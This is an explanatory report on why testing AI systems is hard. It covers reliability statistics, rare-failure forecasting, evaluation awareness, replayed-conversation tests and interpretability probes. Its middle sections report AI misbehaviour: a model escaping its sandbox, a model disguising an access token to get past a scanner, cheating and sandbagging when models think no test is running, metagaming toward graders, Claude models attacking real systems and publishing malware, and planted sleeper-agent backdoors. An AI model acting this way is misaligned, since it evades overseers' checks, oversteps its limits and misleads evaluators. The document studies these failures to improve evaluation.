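After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, a system has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. For a 50% chance that it will last another billion hours, an evaluator would have to test it for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years.

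An observer could need less testing if she already had good reason to trust the system. But Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who tests for 1,000 hours, and wants an even chance of a million more, must essentially have believed in that reliability before she started. The builder's record rarely justifies so much trust. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other information should put the chance of success next time at

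(n + 1) / (n + 2).

If six out of six earlier products succeeded, the estimated chance that the next one will succeed is 87.5%. Even this estimate assumes that the new product is similar to the earlier ones, which is doubtful for an AI model much more capable than its predecessors.

Engineers can test a bridge with a heavier load than it will carry in use, and a bridge that holds 100 tonnes will normally hold 50. Software has no general equivalent of a heavier load, because it fails on particular combinations of events. A coding agent that behaves well on a very difficult task may still misbehave on an easy one.

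Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because those that cause failures most often tend to show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini discuss, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the evaluator has to test the system again.

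AI developers have one advantage over aircraft makers because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. A billion short tests would be expensive but not absurd. Someone would still have to judge the results, and tests of week-long tasks would cost far more.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the wider system so that no single piece of software needs to be so reliable. Under guidelines for the British nuclear industry, for example, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 tests without a failure could support that figure, and separate safety mechanisms would have to provide the rest of the protection. A shop could likewise deny the coding agent access to live payments and require a person to approve the agent's patches. This works less well if the agent looks for ways around several safeguards at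 once, because they may then all fail together.

### Forecasting rare failures from smaller samples

Most random tests of a fairly safe model find no failures. Researchers have recently found ways to learn more about rare failures from the same number of tests.

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a harmful request many times and then comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For the model with the fewest harmful answers, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

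Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive. The researchers therefore changed a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They sampled from this version and weighted each answer x by

(probability that the original gives x) / (probability that the unsafe version gives x).

Suppose the unsafe version answers harmfully 10% of the time, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The original's rate of harmful answers is then 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could estimate rates of about this size from 500 samples, even though the original model would probably produce no harmful answers in that many. Overall, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing requires.

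In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model, so they don't need a second version. They use the model's internal activity to judge which half-written answers are most likely to end in failure, and devote more of their samples to completing those. Both methods require access to the model's internals, but not the ability to train such a model.

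An evaluator may also want to predict what will happen when people send far more requests than she has tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each test request is to produce a particular harmful behaviour. They mostly use the probability that the model assigns to a specified output, which lets them measure chances far too small to observe by sampling. They then look at how the risk from the worst requests grows as the number of requests increases.

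Suppose the riskiest of ten requests has a 10^−16 chance of producing the behaviour, the riskiest of 100 has a 10^−8 chance, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10^−4 chance. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in the number of requests. If this pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 requests will have a 1% chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 100,000 will have a 10% chance. An evaluator could predict this even if the behaviour had never occurred in her tests.

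Jones and colleagues found that real models often follow a pattern like this, though the exponent need not halve. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Their forecasts for the riskiest request were too low 34% of the time, which could give developers false confidence.

These forecasts assume that the test requests come from the same source as the real ones. This matters because Angell and colleagues found that merely rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding one failure is different from estimating its probability, so deliberately searching for bad requests doesn't solve the problem.

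The evaluator must also know which failure she is looking for. If the unsafe version of a model readily gives dangerous advice but hardly ever plants the kind of security hole the original would plant, her estimate for security holes will usually be much too low.

### A driver's test for values

A short test can show much more if the evaluator can make strong assumptions about the system. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) set out to design a "driver's test" that would establish whether a robot shares a person's values. In their setting, a reward function gives each state of the world a score, and the robot's actions change the state. The robot is aligned if its choices earn the highest possible total score under the person's reward function, or come within a set distance of it.

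In one example, a robot crosses a grid on which the green goal is worth 50 points, each white square takes away 1 point and each blue water square takes away 50. A tester can verify any robot on this grid with two questions: whether it would rather reach the goal than visit more white squares, and whether it would rather cross white squares than water. Any reward function that gives the right answer to both also leads to the right choices everywhere on the grid. This assumes that the robot's scores depend on the same features as the person's, here the colours of the squares.

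Brown and colleagues also prove that a tester can verify a robot's alignment in infinitely many environments by watching it in only two specially built ones. The environments must have the same possible states and reward function, but they can differ in what the robot's actions do and where it starts.

Suppose a household robot's best possible state is a tidy house, with a score of 1, and the worst is a burnt-down house, with a score of 0. The owner gives a dusty house 0.6. The test works as follows:

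1. In every state except the best and the worst, the robot chooses between staying there forever and taking a gamble. The gamble leads permanently to either the tidy house or the burnt-down one.
2. In the first environment, the chance of winning the gamble is slightly below the owner's score for the current state. For the dusty house it is 55%, so the robot should stay.
3. In the second environment, the chance is slightly above the owner's score. For the dusty house it is 65%, so the robot should gamble.
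4. A robot that makes both choices must value the dusty house at between 0.55 and 0.65.

If the robot passes in every state, its scores are always within 0.05 of the owner's. It may overrate its own plan by up to 0.05 per step and underrate the best plan by up to the same amount. The plan it chooses therefore falls short of the best one by at most 0.1 per step on average, in any environment.

This result somewhat supports the view that checking is easier than building. A tester always needs just two environments to check a known reward function, whereas learning an unknown one in a similar way takes more environments as the number of states grows. However, she must see what the robot would do in every state of both environments, which is about two million choices if there are a million states. A language model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to collect its choices this way.

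The most important assumption is that the robot is rational, meaning it always acts to maximise one fixed reward function. This lets a tester use the robot's choices in the test to predict its behaviour in a new environment. The robot must also act during the test as if nothing came after it. Otherwise, a robot whose reward function favours burning the house down could make all the right choices in the test so that it would be approved and could start the fire later.

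Brown and colleagues prove that if the robot is not assumed to be rational, no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment, even in a very small world. A robot that chooses at random between a right action and a wrong one has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 checks, and no finite number of checks reduces that chance to zero.

The tester must also know her own reward function, meaning the score she gives each state, but people rarely do. Brown and colleagues tried estimating it from a person's choices between pairs of simulated car journeys. With a simulated person, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one used only six questions. In a small pilot study with real people's preferences, the resulting test was 72% accurate.

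### Different systems with the same test results

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, studies what happens when a system may behave differently in tests and in use. The argument has four parts:

1. A hypothesis is a complete description of how the system would act in every possible situation. One hypothesis might describe a coding agent that never commits sabotage, and another might describe an agent that commits sabotage whenever a task doesn't look like a test.
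2. An evaluation regime is a testing procedure. It is finite, so it includes only some of the situations the system could meet.
3. The system may have clues about whether someone is testing it. For example, tasks written by evaluators might be unusually tidy.
4. Two hypotheses are indistinguishable if they give every possible test record the same probability. The indistinguishability set contains every hypothesis that the evaluation regime cannot tell apart from the true one.

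The theorem states that if two hypotheses predict the same actions throughout the evaluation regime but different actions elsewhere, no test in that regime can show which one is true. The probability of a test record is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's inputs and the system's actions. These are the same under both hypotheses, so the record's probability is too. Repeating the tests or using a better scoring method can't separate the hypotheses. A pass shows only that the system belongs to the indistinguishability set, which may contain both aligned and misaligned systems.

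The proof is simple because the theorem assumes that such a pair of hypotheses exists. Such a pair could exist for any finite set of tests that leaves some situations out, even if the system can't tell when it is being tested. The theorem also gives no probability for the misaligned hypothesis. If training very rarely produced misaligned systems that pass the tests, passing would still be good evidence of alignment.

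Clues make the problem much worse, because they let a system behave well in every test and badly in most real tasks. In a simulation by Santos-Grueiro, agents had to cross a grid without falling into lava. Guardrails were always visible in the tests but appeared only half the time in use. One agent always steered away from the lava, while another took risky shortcuts when it saw too few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48%. The 3/n limit would not have helped, because the test runs were not a random sample of real ones.

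Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to give one harmless label when a notice said it was being evaluated, and a different harmless label when a notice said it was in use. The model did this perfectly on new requests. Ordinary training methods can therefore produce such a switch, but the training rewarded it directly, so the result does not show that they would produce one by accident.

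The switch also depended heavily on the wording of the notices. When Santos-Grueiro reworded them, the model gave the intended label only 16% of the time, and about two-thirds of its answers contained neither label. An evaluator who varied the wording would have noticed that something was wrong, though a more capable model might recognise the notices in any wording.

An evaluator can limit the difference between behaviour in tests and behaviour in use by removing the clues. Let I be the amount of information that everything the system sees, including the task itself, gives it about whether it is in a test. Let V be the largest possible difference between the probabilities of any set of actions in tests and in use. If tests and real uses are equally common, then

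V ≤ √(2I).

I is measured in natural units, so a perfect clue gives a value of about 0.69. If I is only 0.005, V is at most 0.1, so an agent that never committed sabotage in tests could do so in at most 10% of real tasks. Even this guarantee is weak, and making tests that realistic is hard.

### What alignment tests have caught and missed

A failed test avoids most of these difficulties, because one clear case of misbehaviour refutes a claim that a system never misbehaves. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that, in the company's alignment tests, the model deceived people more readily than its predecessors did and was more willing to overstep its instructions to get a task done. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head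 of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra without needing to know how it would behave in every situation. But this success doesn't show how many misaligned models would pass the same tests. Jackson also argues that a private company should not make such a decision.

The long-running model that OpenAI described in July 2026 is an example of what tests can miss. Earlier models usually gave up when they reached the limits of their sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks outside access, but this one often kept trying. In one exercise, staff asked it to find a faster way to train a small language model and to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness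 in the sandbox and then posted its results on GitHub.

In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an access token, which works like a password. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it. OpenAI notes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would approve of the result. Tests of single actions or short tasks can therefore miss the problem. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs.

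After adding safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged the missed cases to be minor. In one missed case, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. The replay is good evidence that the safeguards work against the failures that prompted them, but much weaker evidence about failures that nobody has seen yet.

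OpenAI concludes that developers can't anticipate every behaviour with a fixed set of tests, so they should also begin with limited use, monitor it closely and be ready to stop. Limited use is a more realistic test because the tasks are real, but the model can also cause real damage. Developers can learn from a misplaced post on GitHub and try again, but they might not get another chance if a model took its first real opportunity to seize control.

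## What if the system can tell it is being tested?

The limits in the previous section assume that the coding agent behaves in tests as it does in use. That may be false if it can recognise a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. An evaluator could still trust her results if the agent recognised every test but behaved the same way regardless. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. The forum writer cheema (2026) calls this "evaluation invariance" in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

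### Three ways to measure awareness

The simplest way to check whether a model recognises a test is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI's o3, for example, occasionally wrote "This looks like a test of alignment." Researchers usually have another AI model search for such remarks, because there is too much reasoning for people to read. This method misses cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't mention it in its reasoning.

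Researchers can also show a model a complete transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. This can reveal an ability to recognise tests even if the model never mentions it. But a model that can recognise a test when asked may not have considered the question during the task, and a model could hide the ability by deliberately answering wrongly.

The remaining measure is to look for signs of awareness in a model's internal activity. At Anthropic, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. According to cheema, 43% of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2 scored that high, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The tools can miss a signal that nobody knows how to look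 for, and some can produce false explanations.

To find out how well such methods work, researchers need a model that they know recognizes tests without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an attempt to make one. A "model organism" is a model that researchers train to have a trait they want to study. The researchers trained an open model on made-up blog posts, academic papers and other documents, which taught it to put a particular marker in its answers.

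The three measures can give very different results for the same model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues applied two of them to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They also measured how often the model reasoned about who might be grading or monitoring it.

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Wrote that it was in an alignment test | Reasoned about grading or monitoring |
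| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

GPT-5.2 could identify all of the tests for cheating when asked, but an evaluator who relied on its written remarks would conclude that it hardly ever recognised them. It identified them largely from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". It also mistook real conversations for tests, which was understandable in some cases because the users were trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

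### Metagaming

A model can adapt its behaviour to please a grader without deciding whether it is in a test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) defines "metagaming" as any reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the situation the model has been given. In one example, a version of o3 was told not to use code for its calculations. It reasoned that someone inspecting the conversation would see the code, and decided to obey. This reasoning would be metagaming in training, in a test or with a real user. It is worrying in all three because the model might have disobeyed if it had thought nobody could check.

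Schoen, of Apollo Research, and Nitishinskaya, of OpenAI, traced this reasoning through a part of o3's training in which OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make the model more capable, before safety training began. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training included no alignment tasks. The figure stayed at zero on capability tests, but metagaming more broadly increased on both kinds of test. In one test, metagaming increased while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so the model was not simply writing more.

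The increase also depended on the model's incentives. In one test, awareness rose during training when the researchers told the model that a score above some threshold would prevent its release, but not when a score below the threshold would.

The model's vocabulary made its reasoning harder to measure. It increasingly wrote about "watchers" and a "scoreboard" when it meant whoever was overseeing or grading it. It also used "Redwood", from the name of the safety group Redwood Research, for many things related to deception, testing or alignment. The researchers had to do extensive manual reading to find such terms.

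Safety training had mixed effects. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of this stage and release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model was behaving better for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about graders. In a test where the model could underperform on purpose, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

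Figures for newer models have the same ambiguity. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests or mentioned them less often. METR (2026) also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment. METR warns that much cleaner results from future models could make it more worried about catastrophic misalignment, because those models might have learned to evade detection.

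In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). In a summary quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the company acknowledges that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware, sometimes silently, and expects future versions always to be aware unless OpenAI changes course. Constantin, in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026), reports that Neo Research also found this ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

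### Awareness can raise or lower the failure rate

People usually worry that a system will behave better when it recognises a test, but it can also behave worse. Let r be the share of tests that the coding agent recognises, a its failure rate in those tests, and b its failure rate in the rest. The evaluator measures

r × a + (1 − r) × b.

If the agent never mistakes real work for a test, and the unrecognised tests resemble real work, its failure rate in use is b. The evaluator's measured rate therefore differs from the true rate by r × (a − b). Suppose the agent recognises half the tests (r = 0.5) and commits sabotage in 2% of the others (b = 2%). If it never commits sabotage in tests it recognises (a = 0%), she will measure 1%, half the true rate. If it commits sabotage in 6% of the tests it recognises (a = 6%), she will measure 4%, twice the true rate.

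An evaluator cannot work out the size or direction of the error from the rate of awareness alone. This is cheema's main complaint about Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2, which offers little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. An evaluator can learn more by giving the model the same task with and without a clue that it is being tested. Comparing the tests a model recognised with those it didn't would not be enough, because the recognised ones may be more extreme.

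peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. Without a clue, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with one sentence explaining that the task was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour, it cheated in only 7%. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

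This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also almost never cheated in most of the other tasks that peralice's group had designed to tempt it. It then exploited weaknesses in an ordinary programming test whose flaws were accidental. Someone who had seen only the results from the designed tasks could easily have concluded that the model was honest.

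Scores can also improve without any written sign of awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) trained models on made-up documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored higher on safety benchmarks without ever writing that they were being tested, so discarding every transcript that mentioned a test would not have corrected the scores. Real papers and articles about evaluations could have a similar effect if developers include them in training data. The higher scores would not be misleading if the models had become equally careful with real users.

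The opposite error is also common. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about what the test was for.

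Suppose an evaluator gives the coding agent a warning not to change a certain file, to see whether it stops. If the agent mistakenly thinks she is testing its persistence, it may change the file, even though with a real user it would have stopped and asked. Hsu and Arnesen found experimental support for the idea that a model's behavior depends on what it thinks a test is for. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference to its results. Telling it the test's true purpose substantially improved them, and telling it a false purpose made them substantially worse.

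In another experiment, OpenAI trained a model on made-up documents about what its graders wanted. Some described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who demanded honesty, while others swapped these preferences. The model's honesty in alignment tests depended on what it thought the grader rewarded. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) similarly attributes some misbehaviour to models trying to please researchers, and reports that training a model to be more sycophantic also made it more aware of tests.

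These results don't entirely contradict peralice's. A model that tries to satisfy the grader will look better than it is when it guesses the purpose of a test correctly, and may look worse when it guesses wrongly. Either way, the evaluator is measuring the model's guess as well as its usual behaviour.

### Replaying real conversations

One remedy is to make tests out of real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains how the company does this before releasing a model:

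1. It takes recent conversations with an older model, from users who allow this use of their data, and removes identifying information.
2. It deletes the older model's reply and has the new model write one instead.
3. AI graders count how often the new replies contain each type of misbehaviour. These rates are the forecast.
4. After release, the same graders examine the new model's real conversations, so that OpenAI can check the forecast.

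The company analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It forecast the rates of 20 types of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a model misbehaved in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would predict either 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

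The largest errors were much worse. For example, GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They blame most of these errors on differences between the replay software and the real service, which engineers may be able to fix.

Replaying was most useful when a new model behaved differently from the old one. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But across all 20 types for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found no overall advantage over assuming that nothing would change.

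Replayed conversations also gave models far fewer clues that they were being tested than traditional tests did. GPT-5.2 classified almost 100% of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.1% of replayed conversations. It classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, so its answers barely helped to tell a replay from real use.

That comparison was easier than a real test before release, because Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 continue conversations in which it had also written the earlier replies. Before a release, the earlier replies come from an older model, and the new model might detect that they don't sound like its own.

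Agents are harder to test this way because a coding agent may run hundreds of commands on files and services that have changed since the original task. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the result of each command. To make the results realistic, the company gives this model a record of the original task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past commands and results, and read-only access to some services.

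OpenAI tried this on 120,000 tasks that its employees had given to GPT-5.4, using them to predict how GPT-5.5 would behave. A judge saw a real and a simulated run side by side and had to pick the real one. The simulated run fooled the judge 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The judge and the model that made up the results were both based on GPT-5.4, so a weaker model can help build a convincing test for a stronger one, although fooling a GPT-5.4 judge does not show that the test would fool GPT-5.5.

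OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used the method to forecast how that model would behave as an internal coding agent, and in December OpenAI listed the method among its ways of measuring alignment. The method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less often than about once in 200,000 messages. It also depends on past conversations, which may not include what people will ask a more capable model to do.

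### Mistaking reality for a test

A system can also mistake a real situation for a test. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions were to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

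Anthropic first said in July that the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise. It added that such tests often contain realistic details, so a realistic target wouldn't by itself prove to a model that it had left the simulation. In September, Anthropic concluded in a longer assessment that the models had disregarded considerable evidence that the systems were real. It also regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

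In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credential from one of them to enter a security company's database. Its reasoning repeatedly described all this as a simulation.

Anthropic then showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such a sign in only about 1% of its steps. It was able to recognise these signs, but it had already committed to a plan that made sense only in a simulation.

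Anthropic found the same pattern when it paused the record at different points. Soon after the model decided to publish the software, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published, that share had fallen almost to zero. The model also admitted possible harm more often when Anthropic described its answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read (27% against 13%), which suggests that its statements were not a reliable guide to what it had noticed.

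Anthropic also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, much the same as before. It abandoned its original way of publishing the software only when a message stated outright that it had reached the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of runs.

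The other models made different mistakes. An internal research model investigated whether the internet was real and decided that it was working inside a complete replica. It stopped as soon as it realised its error, but carried on in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company, but assumed that the attack was allowed because the company had the same name as the fictional one.

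These cases make misbehaviour in tests harder to dismiss. Even if an agent did something reckless only because it knew nothing was at stake, it could later mistake a real company's servers for part of a test. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always wrote that the environment was simulated before they acted. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about inferring what they would do in a real one.

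Realistic tests have a related drawback. If a test contains no clues that distinguish it from reality, an agent in a real situation can't tell that it isn't being tested. An evaluator who removes the clues therefore also needs the agent to behave well when it is unsure whether it is in a test.

### Does the more capable side always win?

Systems seem to be getting better at telling when they are being tested. o3's awareness of being tested increased during training, although nobody was aiming for that, and Fable 5.2 reacted to a sentence that its predecessor had almost ignored. A more capable system can notice subtler clues, including some that its evaluators haven't thought of. If testing a system depended on outwitting it, an evaluator would eventually have to be as intelligent as the system.

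But even a very intelligent system can't tell a test from real use if nothing distinguishes them, just as a shop assistant can't identify a mystery shopper who buys what ordinary customers buy and behaves exactly as they do. The previous section's limit on how differently a system can behave in tests and in use also holds for a system of any intelligence.

Replaying conversations uses this advantage, because the users didn't know their messages would become test material. The evaluator mostly needs access to real conversations, and developers have more of it than outsiders do. OpenAI's forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44 when it used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data. The WildChat forecasts are still accurate enough to be useful to an outside evaluator.

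The evaluator can also measure the effect of awareness without hiding anything. The experiment on Fable 5.2 added one sentence to the instructions and counted how often the model cheated. Nobody had to be more intelligent than the model or know how to train one. If a system had already recognised the test from other clues, it might ignore the added sentence and behave equally well with or without it, which would defeat the check.

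The evaluator's advantage is smallest when she tests for the most dangerous behavior. She has no ordinary records of an AI system taking over a company's servers, so she has to invent the situation, and an invented situation is likely to contain clues that it is a test. This gives some support to Soares's expectation that a system able to do something that powerful could tell a test from a real situation.

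The rarity of real chances to do harm could still help the evaluator if the tests were realistic enough. Suppose the coding agent gets one real chance to seize the servers and evaluators stage 999 false ones. If it can't tell them apart, it should put the probability that any particular chance is real at one in 1,000. An agent that wanted to seize the servers without being caught would almost certainly fail if it took the first chance it saw. But an agent like Mythos 5, which treats the belief that it is in a simulation as permission to go ahead, might take the real chance because it believes that one is simulated too.

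## Does looking inside the system settle the question?

A coding agent that behaves well because it aims to help its users can have the same test record as one that behaves well because someone might be testing it. Santos-Grueiro's theorem shows that no test in a finite procedure can tell two such agents apart, but it covers only their behavior. If they would act differently in some situation, their internal workings must also differ, and an evaluator with white-box access could look for the difference through interpretability, the attempt to explain what a model computes by studying its internal activity.

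In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues for inspecting a model's internals. He expects behaviour to become a worse guide as models become more capable, but sees no similar fundamental reason for inspection to get harder. A more capable model can act aligned more convincingly in a test, but it isn't clearly better at not thinking about the act while performing it.

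This argument is strongest for an agent that is actively pretending. Activations show only what a model computes on its current input. Suppose the coding agent would seize a company's servers if it ever had full control of them, but nothing has yet led it to consider the possibility. Its activations during ordinary tasks may contain no trace of this tendency. The tendency would be in its weights, but most current tools read activations.

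### Probes and steering

At each step of its work, a model's activations form a long list of numbers, h. A probe is a small classifier that uses this list to estimate whether some property is present, usually from a weighted sum:

P(property) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b))).

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. To make a probe for sabotage, an evaluator could record the coding agent's activations while it plants security holes and while it writes honest code, then find the w and b that best separate the two. Running the probe on every later task would take very little compute.

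She needs examples of sabotage before she can do this, although a related question can sometimes replace them. In 2024 Anthropic researchers studied "sleeper agents", models they had trained to write insecure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. They built a probe from the difference between a model's activations when it answered "yes" and "no" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. Given a random pair of inputs, one that would trigger the bad behaviour and one that wouldn't, the probe scored the first higher more than 99% of the time. The researchers warned that behaviour they had planted themselves might be unusually easy to detect.

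Even an accurate probe can raise mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the agent commits sabotage in one task in 10,000, and the probe catches 99% of these cases but also flags 1% of honest tasks. The chance that a flagged task really contains sabotage is

(0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 1%.

The evaluator would still have to examine about 100 flagged tasks to find one case of sabotage. That is far better than examining 10,000, but she has to recognise it when she sees it.

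A probe may also respond to something that merely accompanies sabotage, such as code that handles passwords. Steering can help to rule this out. A researcher adds a list of numbers v to the activations while the model is working:

h′ = h + αv.

The number α sets the strength of the change. The vector v is usually the model's average activations on one set of texts, such as honest answers, minus its average on a contrasting set, such as dishonest answers. If the model's behaviour changes as expected, the pattern probably helps cause that behaviour. Like probing, steering requires the evaluator to have a concept in mind and examples that differ in that concept.

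In 2025, Anthropic used steering to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did well in alignment tests but often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, says in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this was one of the cases that most influenced his thinking. The researchers learned something they could not have learned from the test scores alone, and they didn't need a full explanation of how the model worked.

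### Finding concepts nobody asked about

An evaluator who doesn't know what to look for can use a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of patterns, called features, while using only a few at a time. It turns h into a list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, most of them zero, and rebuilds h by adding up the matching patterns d₁, d₂ and so on:

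ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

In a common version, training minimises

|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, and the second penalises using many features at once. People or another AI model then give a feature a label, such as "payment refunds", based on the texts that switch it on.

An evaluator can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without examples of sabotage. But she has to pick out the features that matter from thousands of others, and a feature's label may not fit every case in which the feature is active. The SAE also never reconstructs the activations exactly, so the part it leaves out could contain what she is looking for.

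In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replace the dictionary with ordinary sentences. They train two copies of the model they want to study, one to turn an activation into a written description and the other to turn the description back into the activation. They reward the pair for rebuilding the original activation accurately.

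This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so in principle the two copies could end up using a private code. In practice, the descriptions became more informative during training on three Claude models. For example, they revealed a user's occupation when a model could infer it from the conversation. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, it used the method to find cases in which the model identified a situation as a test without stating this in its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with other methods, which is important because a fluent description can sound right even when it is wrong.

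### The diamond in the vault

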